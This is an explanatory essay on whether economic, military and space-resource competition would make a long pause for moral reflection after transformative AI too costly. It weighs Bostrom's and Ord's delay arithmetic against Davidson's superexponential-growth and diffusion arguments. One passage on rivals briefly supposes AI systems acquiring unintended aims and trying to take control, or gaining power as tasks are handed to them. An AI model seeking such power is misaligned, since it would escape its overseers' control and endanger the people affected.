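# Would competition make a pause for moral reflection after transformative AI too costly?

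## What a pause for reflection means and who might race through it

The long reflection is a proposed long period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. Its proponents most often have in mind the settlement of space. A civilisation that sends people or machines to other stars also spreads its values, and may have no way to recall either. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have done the most to promote the idea. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of doing good.

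Their case starts from moral error. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill pointed to Aristotle, who cared deeply about ethics and was far ahead of his time on many questions, but still defended slavery. People alive today probably hold some view that later generations will find just as abominable. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* applies this idea to space settlement: settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, those who left sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and those who leave now might take factory farming.

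Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) makes the long reflection the middle stage of a plan for humanity. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, then reflect, and then act on its conclusions. The forum post *What is existential security?* reproduces Ord's arithmetic for why security comes first. At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, and a reflection of 10,000 years would have about a 63 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe, however long it reflected.

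Proposed lengths for the pause range from centuries to millions of years. Ord guessed "centuries (or more)" in a note to his book, quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's commentary. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists his figure alongside the following ones. Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in a 2019 research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years. Wei Dai, in an essay of the same year, wrote of thousands or millions. MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one 2018 interview and of perhaps a million in another. He thinks humanity can spare that much time because it would be a small part of our future, and he compares it to the time people sensibly take before committing to a career. In a future of a billion years, 10,000 years corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

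That comparison treats humanity as one person planning one life. A person who spends an afternoon thinking about careers does not usually lose them to someone else in the meantime, but countries and companies that pause to reflect might lose their options to rivals.

Transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, makes the problem more pressing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Decisions about settling space, which once seemed a matter for distant descendants, would then arise during the careers of politicians now in office.

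The same technology might also shorten the reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a 2020 critique, Felix Stocker cited estimates that all the humans who ever lived have performed about 10^36 mental computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 every second. If computation can settle moral questions, the answers might take days. Stocker doubted that philosophy works this way, and he added that the years spent building such a machine would bring the same dangers as a long reflection. MacAskill has nonetheless come to allow that reflection with the help of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in every domain) might not take very long in calendar time. He wrote this in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He now treats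 the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which a very good future is likely, whatever that future turns out to be.

A short pause gives rivals less time to get ahead, but they still could, because in a period of very fast growth a few months could matter as much as decades do now.

### What exactly would stop

Advocates and critics of a pause often mean different things by the word. A pause could stop all economic growth, stop only the claiming of new resources, or allow both and delay only irreversible decisions about how to use the resources. The strength of the competitive objection, that whoever waits will lose out to whoever does not, varies greatly among the three.

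The objection is strongest against a halt to all growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if the American economy had grown by 1.5 percent a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3 percent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. If a country stopped growing entirely while an equally large rival kept growing at 3 percent a year, its economy would be about one-nineteenth the size of the rival's after a century. Hardly anyone defends a halt of this kind. *For A Deep Reflection*, which favours a pause, calls a thousand-year freeze on progress untenable and reports that Ord never meant his proposal so exactly.

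Under a halt to new claims, factories, laboratories and trade would keep running on resources that already have owners, but nobody would take possession of asteroids, sunlight in open space or other stars. MacAskill's 2018 sketch was close to this, describing a rich and technically advanced society that holds off for now on moving to the stars. If one party observed the halt while a rival ignored it, its loss could be nearly total if the first arrival can take and hold everything of value, or small if plenty remains for latecomers. The loss also depends heavily on whether other parties accept the rule of first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first.

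In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a less demanding pause. He would have humanity wait before making "major irreversible changes" to its future, which leaves room for growth and perhaps for claiming resources. On this reading, a country might own a thousand asteroids and still put off deciding whether to turn them into cities, computers or nothing at all. Its rivals would gain little from the delay, since the country would still own the asteroids. They would gain more if it delayed using resources that could bring in more resources or weapons. Putting off building a field of solar collectors, for example, would slow the country's growth.

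So the narrowest pause puts those who observe it at the smallest disadvantage to competitors. It is also the hardest to define, because claiming stars can itself be irreversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. In that case the first division of the stars would be permanent. This would be a form of lock-in, in which some values or holders of power can no longer be displaced. A state that claimed a galaxy "provisionally" would already have settled who gets to decide about it. Stocker found a similar difficulty in the part of Ord's plan that comes before the reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the reflection was supposed to examine choices that large before anyone made them.

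### The rivalries and the rivals

Economic rivalry is the most familiar reason for not waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could make it last by buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, filing huge numbers of patents, or shaping regulation in its own favour while it still had the influence to do so. A party that paused would give others time to do these things.

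Military rivalry has higher stakes than economic rivalry, because a country that falls behind in wealth may remain comfortable and independent, but may lose its independence if it falls far enough behind in arms. Military rivalry can also make the leading power more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power which sees a challenger about to overtake it may go to war before that happens. They describe a related case in which a nuclear power is close to an effective missile defence. If it expects its rivals to get one too, it may feel pressed to strike before its advantage disappears.

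Competitors might also race for resources in space that nobody owns. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and many materials that are scarce here are far more abundant on asteroids and other bodies, so industry in space could outgrow everything on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that whoever got there first might come to dominate everyone else without military action and without making anyone poorer. A race that leaves nobody poorer is unusual, and it is hard to object to under ordinary rules, which mostly forbid taking things from people who have them.

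These rivalries intensify one another. Wealth pays for weapons, and resources from space would add to both. A treaty that froze claims in space but let an arms race continue on Earth would be under constant strain, because each side would see the untouched asteroids as a way to get ahead militarily.

In most discussions, the rivals are states, above all the United States and China, or blocs such as the Western allies. Companies could be rivals too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a firm at the technological frontier could even build its own automated military during a very fast industrial expansion. AI systems might become rivals if they acquired aims that their makers did not intend and tried to take control. They could also gain power without any hostile aim, if governments and firms gradually handed tasks over to them to keep up with competitors that did the same. An agreement between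 the United States and China to pause would therefore work only if each could also restrain its own companies and AI systems.

Competition may also affect which values prevail among the rivals. A country that protects its environment, or grants legal protection to digital beings, may grow more slowly than one without such scruples. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, power then shifts towards the least conscientious, and the conscientious lower their standards to keep up. This is awkward for a proposal meant to improve values, because the conclusions of the parties most inclined to stop and reflect would count for least.

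### Pausing alone and pausing together

A pause can be unilateral, where one country, company or group halts while its rivals carry on, or coordinated, where all the relevant rivals halt together. In the interview Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that slowing the development of dangerous technology would not be very hard if humanity were playing a "single player game". In reality, if one country holds off, others may run ahead. At the time, he advised against campaigning for slower progress. By the summer of 2026, he was recommending a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China, according to the summary of another interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). That proposal has the form of a coordinated pause, though its purpose is safety rather than moral reflection.

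Stocker doubted that any such pause could last. If one group believes that being first to explore the galaxy is worth more to it than finishing the reflection, it will break the pause. Others can foresee this, so they expect less from waiting and have more reason to break the pause themselves. In the end, nobody believes that the reflection will be completed. The only remedy Stocker could see was an authoritarian institution strong enough to hold everyone back.

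The argument is sound for parties who would rather go first even if everyone else waits, but weaker for those who would gladly wait if the others did. Parties of the second kind need a way to check on each other and a way to make breaking the pause unprofitable, which is much less than a world dictatorship. Which kind the real rivals are depends on how much they would gain by going first.

A party with a comfortable lead could pause alone. In a working note published by Forethought, MacAskill proposed that the United States commit in advance to stopping frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that explosive progress was beginning. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, the rights of digital beings and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. A country whose lead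 is much longer than a month would stay ahead even if nobody else stopped. MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months, and that laggards would have an extra month to try to steal the leader's models. Even on favourable assumptions, this reasoning covers only a pause shorter than the lead. That might allow a month of treaty-drafting, but Ord's centuries of reflection would require everyone to pause.

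### What everyone loses and what one party loses

Much of the disagreement about pausing comes from two meanings of the word "cost". The absolute cost of delay is the share of all reachable resources or value lost to everyone because everyone waits. The relative cost is the share of wealth, power or resources that a party loses to rivals because it waits and they do not.

Two farmers in a valley own equal fields, and each harvests a hundred sacks of grain a year. If both skip a season, the valley loses two hundred sacks, but the farmers are still equal the following year. If only one skips, the valley loses half as much, but that farmer has bills to pay and nothing to sell, while the neighbour has grain and money and may buy the farm. The farmer who skipped is far worse off than if both had skipped, perhaps permanently.

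Humanity as a whole can therefore lose almost nothing by pausing, even if a particular country that paused would fall disastrously behind its rivals. That country's loss doesn't prove that the world loses much, since what one party gives up another usually gains. Whether the shift matters to anyone else depends on who wins and what the winner goes on to do.

Five positions on the question have taken shape:

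- Waiting is nearly free, because a delay shared by everyone would use up only a minute fraction of what the universe offers, as Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have estimated.
- A country that pauses while others keep growing loses its share of the world economy, and may never get it back.
- Rivals can claim resources now and decide later how to use them, so that reflection need not wait for the race to end.
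- Rivals should agree on rules for claiming and sharing resources before the race begins.
- Nobody should stop competition for the sake of reflection, a view close to that of the economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

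## The view that waiting costs almost nothing

The figures behind this view come from *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) concluded that a small gain in safety would justify delaying space settlement by millions of years. He concluded this even though he estimated that humanity forgoes so many lives with every moment of delay that any delay looks like a catastrophe. Ord later reached a similar conclusion from the physics of an expanding universe.

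### Counting the lives

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. One star could then run 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, that makes 10^38 lives a century. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10^29 fewer lives.

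Some people doubt that a simulation could be a person, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for biological humans. With ten billion people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 fewer lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

The argument assumes that these lives would be worth living and that a good life matters just as much when many other people also have one. It does not require utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by the total wellbeing they produce. Someone who cares about friendship, noble character or art should also regret the waste if they think more of these things is better.

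### Why safety outranks speed

It seems to follow that, for a utilitarian, almost nothing could matter more than speeding up technology. Bostrom rejected this because a delay would only shorten the settled future, while an existential catastrophe, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, would eliminate all or most of it.

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". If the settled future lasted a billion years and were equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose one percent of its value. One extra percentage point of existential risk would lose the same amount on average. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the break-even delay is longer still. The delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent in 2003 were years or decades, so he advised utilitarians to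 put safety first and not to worry about speed.

Ord generalised the calculation in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He drew humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value realised at each moment, so the area under it is the future's total value. A delay slides the curve to the right. If something outside our control fixes the end date, such as the death of the stars, humanity loses some time at its final level and gains an equal time at its present one. The loss is the difference between the two levels multiplied by the length of the delay, and it does not depend on how long the future is. Reducing the risk of extinction saves a share of the whole area, which grows with the length of the future. So the longer humanity can expect to last, the less a given delay matters compared with a given risk of extinction.

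A delay can even be harmless on this account. If humanity will end itself, say with a weapon it is bound to invent at a certain stage of progress, then delaying all progress also delays the end. Humanity still passes through the same later stages, and it gets extra time at its present level.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Bostrom's calculation counts delay as lost time, but distant galaxies also move permanently out of reach while we wait. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how quickly this happens.

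In the standard model of cosmology, space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the distance to all other galaxies keeps growing. A light signal sent today could reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years. It would never reach one farther away, because the space ahead would grow faster than the light could cross it. For a signal sent next year, the limit will be about one light year closer, measured on a grid that expands with space.

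The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so when the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion, the volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in five billion. The sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year.

Ord's estimates for longer delays, together with a figure for 10,000 years worked out at the same rate, are as follows:

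| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | about 0.0002% (two millionths) |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our own group |

No spacecraft could travel as fast as light, but this hardly affects the percentage of reachable matter lost to delay. Ships that averaged a tenth of light speed could travel only a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as much matter. Each year of delay would reduce their range by the same percentage as at light speed, so the share of reachable matter lost would also be the same. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2 percent of light speed.

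Stars also burn fuel while humanity waits. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* gives a rough argument from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that covers every kind of physical decay. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were now disappearing much faster than one part in ten billion a year, and observations seem to support this. Ord adds that stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light. Matter falling into a black hole gives off nearly 6 percent of its mass as light, so the lost starlight would matter little to a civilisation that could exploit this. Some theorists even think a civilisation would benefit from waiting for the universe to cool, which is called the aestivation hypothesis.

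Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is the least certain part of the physics. The standard model treats its density as constant. If the density increased over time, space would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time. If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no fixed limit to what ships could reach, and less would be lost by waiting. Measurements so far fit the standard model but do not rule out these alternatives.

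### A huge number and a tiny fraction

At Bostrom's rate, a pause of 10,000 years would mean 10^40 fewer lives. That is one in every 100,000 of the 10^45 lives that a settled supercluster would hold if it lasted a billion years. As a fraction, the loss is almost nothing, although calling it that sounds monstrous when the loss is stated as a number of lives.

Which figure should guide a decision depends on what the pause would achieve. A period of reflection is meant to improve the whole future, by making it more likely to happen or better if it does. Its benefit, like the loss from waiting, is therefore a fraction of the future's total value, and the total cancels out when the two are compared. If 10,000 years of thought made the future even one part in 1,000 better, the gain would be a hundred times the loss from the lost time and about five hundred times the loss from the lost galaxies.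 If the reflection achieved nothing, those 10^40 lives would be lost for no benefit. The loss is small only relative to the possible gain, and we cannot work out the size of that gain from the physics.

The pause must also be safe. The EA Forum entry puts the loss from ten years of delay at about a billionth of all attainable value, and the loss from a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years at a million times more. Even a risk of one in a million per century would add up to one in 10,000 over a 10,000-year pause. That is about fifty times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable, which supports Ord's plan to reach existential security first.

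### If later goods count for less

These calculations give a good life the same weight whenever it is lived. Economists usually discount the future, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a delay of a century would remove about 63 percent of the future's present value, and a delay of 10,000 years would remove practically all of it. For a 10,000-year pause to lose less than 1 percent, the rate could be no more than about one ten-thousandth of a percent a year. Bostrom noted that the waste would remain enormous under some degree of discounting, but the claim that waiting loses almost nothing fails even at a very small rate.

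Ord answers that the usual reasons for discounting do not apply here. Economists discount money because it can earn interest and because people in the future will probably be richer and need it less, but neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. The chance that humanity will die out first is a real reason to give later benefits less weight, but he would estimate that risk directly, since it can change over time and our choices affect it. The remaining reason is simply preferring to have good things sooner. People may feel this way about their own lives, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit. Ord also thinks people deserve equal treatment whenever they live, and says most moral philosophers agree. His answer is persuasive for someone choosing on behalf of all generations, but it gives no reason to expect a government or a company to be so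 patient.

### If someone else is out there

Delay might also lose humanity much more if it had alien competitors. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled two civilisations that expand at the same constant speed, each keeping whatever it reaches first. In his main case, the younger one sets out as soon as it sees the older one begin to expand. But the older one has kept expanding while that light travelled. If both expand at nine-tenths of light speed, the older one has already covered nine-tenths of the distance between them.

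The younger civilisation can lose most of its prospects this way. If the two civilisations start three billion light years apart and travel at 60 percent of light speed, the younger one gets about 27 percent of the volume it could have settled alone, by Olson's formula. At 90 percent of light speed it gets about 6 percent, and at 99 percent it gets less than 1 percent. Above roughly three-quarters of light speed, faster ships reduce the territory it gets in absolute terms, because the older civilisation has them too. Greater distance gives little protection, and two such neighbours in different parts of the sky could enclose it on every side.

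Most of this loss comes from the older civilisation's head start, which humanity could not undo by hurrying. At nine-tenths of light speed, the younger civilisation would lose about thirty millionths of its remaining territory by waiting another 10,000 years. That is about fifteen times what it would lose in an empty universe, but still very little. By waiting a million years, it would lose about 0.3 percent. So alien rivals could greatly reduce what humanity can hope for, while a pause of ordinary length would still lose little of what remains.

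The exception is an alien civilisation that has almost reached us. Humanity might get little warning, since the frontier of a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light follows close behind the first light from it. Olson points out that if such speeds are easy to reach, astronomers would probably see nothing even if aliens had already transformed a substantial part of the universe.

### The people who would die waiting

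Anyone alive today could object that a delay that is trivial for humanity is longer than they have left to live. Bostrom addressed this objection in the last part of his 2003 paper by considering a person-affecting form of utilitarianism. On this view, we have duties to people who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring more people into existence. Extinction is then bad because it would shorten the lives of people now alive by about forty years on average, not because it would prevent 10^45 other lives. Reducing existential risk would be very important, but it would compete with causes such as relieving poverty and disease.

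Speed becomes important on this view if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, for instance because medical advances halt ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the benefits arrive.

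More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compared AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. People now alive have about forty years left on average, but if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching it would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 97 percent.

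A more realistic choice is when to launch. Roughly one life in forty is lost with each year of waiting, so in Bostrom's basic model waiting is worthwhile only while safety research lowers the risk by about that much a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months. In a fuller model, researchers make their fastest progress on safety once they can study the finished system, and the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. In every version with a moderate starting risk and steady progress on safety, the best delay is far shorter than a long reflection.

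The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom found the paper's conclusions abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he treated it as a case for accelerating AI when the race towards superintelligence was already endangering everyone. Bostrom had written that his models did not by themselves support any particular policy. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also meant to study timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but put this off to limit the paper's length and might never do it. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently his, adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. So the 2026 paper answers a different moral question from the 2003 one rather than retracting it, and its answer allows far less delay.

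The objection also depends on what the pause would stop. Bostrom's 2026 models concern delaying the launch of superintelligence, which would also delay medicine that people need to survive. A long reflection that began after superintelligence could postpone settling space without interrupting medical care. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a constant risk of death, about half the people alive at the start would live through a 1,000-year reflection, though fewer than one in 1,000 would see the end of a 10,000-year one. The wait would not shorten their lives, but they would miss whatever the resources of space could have added. Bostrom was unsure in 2003 how much that would be. Great wealth does not seem to make people today dramatically happier, but future technology might turn resources into greatly enlarged minds.

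### One civilisation, one decision

Bostrom's and Ord's calculations treat humanity as a single agent with a single plan, but the people making the decision would also care about their own lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more dangerous gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A ruler or company founder who hopes to live to see the results has a personal reason to hurry, even if everyone agrees that humanity would lose little by waiting.

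There would also be more than one actor. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom described a leading developer that pauses alone until a competitor catches up, and he estimated that the developer then in front led by a few months. Neither his 2003 paper nor Ord's table includes such a competitor. At Ord's yearly rate, humanity would lose two millionths of the reachable galaxies if nobody set out for 10,000 years. If half of humanity waited and the other half left at once, humanity as a whole would lose even less, but those who waited might find half the galaxies still free, or none. How many were left would depend on how fast settlers spread and whether they could keep what they took, as in Hanson's model of competing interstellar colonists, and not on the expansion of space.

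The case for reflection depends on some uses of the galaxies being much better than others, so even an impartial person, who cares only that the galaxies are used well, has reason to care who gets them. Suppose that a pause by one party let a less thoughtful rival take a tenth of the reachable universe, and that the rival created only half as much value there as the first party would have. The future would be 5 percent worse, which is 25,000 times the loss from the galaxies that become unreachable during a 10,000-year pause.

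## The view that a country that pauses loses its share of the world economy

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size that double every year. One country halts all growth for ten years to reflect. Its rival's economy doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times as large, so the country that halted produces about 0.1 percent of their joint output. If the economies instead double every 30 years, roughly as countries' economies have in recent history, the rival's grows by about a quarter during the halt, and the country that halted still produces about 44 percent.

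A country that misses n doublings is left with a share of 1/(1 + 2^n), which is a third after one doubling, about 3 percent after five and about 0.1 percent after ten. If economies came to double every month, a ten-month halt would reduce the country's share as much as the ten-year halt in the first example. Slowing down reduces it less than stopping. A country that doubled every two years while its rival doubled every year would miss five doublings in a decade rather than ten, and would keep about 3 percent of the total instead of 0.1 percent.

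A country that pauses keeps the factories and income it had when it stopped, but its share of the world economy falls until it grows at its rival's pace again. With steady growth, this loss is permanent but happens only once, and a government could calculate its size in advance. A pause would be far more dangerous if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones, because the country's share would then keep falling after the pause ended.

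### When larger economies grow faster

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that AI could bring this about. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let a country dominate the world.

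Davidson's argument starts from a feedback loop. A rich economy today can buy more machines but not more people to work them. If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson had found a similar loop in history while working on an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For most of the last 10,000 years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. AI workers could restore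 the loop. In 2021 Davidson judged growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain.

Growth of this kind is superexponential, which means the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates it with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the economy's initial size, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

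Suppose two countries have Y0 = 1 and k = 0.05, so each has an initial growth rate of 5 percent a year when it begins growing. One grows without pausing, while the other does not grow for the first five years and then follows the same path.

| Year | Country that never stops | Country that pauses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 19.9 | 200 | 3.9 | about 51 |

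At the end of the pause, the leader's economy is a third larger than the other country's. It is twice as large by year 15 and about 51 times as large by year 19.9, whereas with steady growth it would have stayed a third larger. Throughout this time, the other country's economy is as large as the leader's was five years before. The gap in size widens because the leader grows by a larger factor in each five-year period. Davidson gives an example closer to present conditions. At 3 percent growth, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times larger.

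In year 20 the equation makes the leader's economy infinite, which cannot happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects such a curve to hold all the way. It may fit well for a while and then flatten out when it reaches some limit, as exponential growth does. Ord also shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He is writing about AI systems that design their successors, but factories that build factories also need time, probably more than AI systems do.

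If growth settles at some fastest doubling time, a follower that stays a fixed number of years behind the leader will also stay behind by a fixed ratio. With a five-year lag, the leader's economy would be 32 times the size of the follower's if economies could double once a year at best, and less than six times the size if doubling took two years. If they could double every month, the ratio would be about a billion billion. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology both mental labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing that would hold back the industrial feedback loop until natural resources become scarce. A country considering a pause therefore needs to know how fast machines could ultimately multiply, but nobody has a firm estimate.

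### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The equation leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely with one another grow together as a bloc, and a larger bloc grows faster than a smaller one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another but not with it, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

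Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce over 70 percent of the total. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and only brought its share from 1 percent to 8. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. By his figures their share is about 50.5 percent, so losing Japan alone would bring it below half.

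Trade does little to protect a country that pauses. It would help only if the country's partners kept growing and kept trading with it, and a bloc that already had most of the world economy could do without that trade.

A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, and other steps in chip-making happen all over the world. A sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could use this strong fallback position to bargain for trade on terms that preserved its lead, or it could withdraw from trade so gradually that its output never fell. If the economy doubled every year, or even every week, the leader might think lasting dominance was worth a temporary loss.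 Davidson assumes that a break in trade would hurt every country about equally, but one that relied heavily on foreign chip-making machines might suffer more than its rivals.

Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that people stage coups despite the precedent this sets, and that AI might help a bloc's members commit to never splitting. He puts more weight on the possibility that a shared ideology would hold a bloc together. A single country would have even less to fear, since its government could stop one half from breaking away.

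### Copying the leader

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of inventions through trade, copying or theft. Those behind can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China each grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technology. In AI, the American company OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon copied American training methods and improved on them.

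A government that wanted to stop this would have to restrain its own companies, which would be eager to sell abroad. AI could supply plenty of designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI system might show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build more robots there. If the American government banned such sales, the United States would have a larger share of a smaller world economy. Its companies would lose the most from the ban, and Chinese competitors might take their place.

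Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

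Some of his critics think that secrecy would become much easier once AI systems did the research. No employee would know the secrets, so nobody could sell them or take them to a new job, and foreign spies could not get hired to steal them. Copying also takes time. If engineers needed a year to reverse-engineer a foreign product and build their own version, a leader advancing a hundred times faster than today would by then have made as much progress as we now make in a century, and the copy would be worthless.

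Davidson has replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying about as much as invention. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's during the industrial expansion. If AI improved extremely fast, even a six-month gap could leave the followers with systems too weak to understand what they were copying. The followers would have a better chance of catching up if AI stopped improving while industry still had years of growth ahead.

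How well a country could copy others after a pause would thus depend on what it had paused. A country that stopped claiming asteroids but kept improving its AI would keep its full ability to learn from them, but a country that stopped AI research during the fastest period of progress would have to study the products of much better AI systems using old ones.

The AI industry offers some evidence about how well followers can copy leaders. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considered whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep pace with them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own versions of o1 within months. Companies can also use distillation,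 which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but does not remove it. The leaders could also prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves or to chosen customers.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A whole economy seven months behind the leader would be only about 1 percent smaller if both doubled every 30 years. It would be a third smaller if they doubled every year, and if they doubled every month, the leader would be 128 times as large.

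The American government is already trying to block the spread of AI to China, but its controls have so far made copying harder without stopping it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. But Chinese organisations are adapting. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

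Diffusion also matters when the leader pauses, because its followers then have less to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore focus less on the present gap than on how it would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies have their own chips, researchers and data, but they also benefit from distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more their progress depends on American sources, the less they would catch up during an American pause.

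### Could a single company do it?

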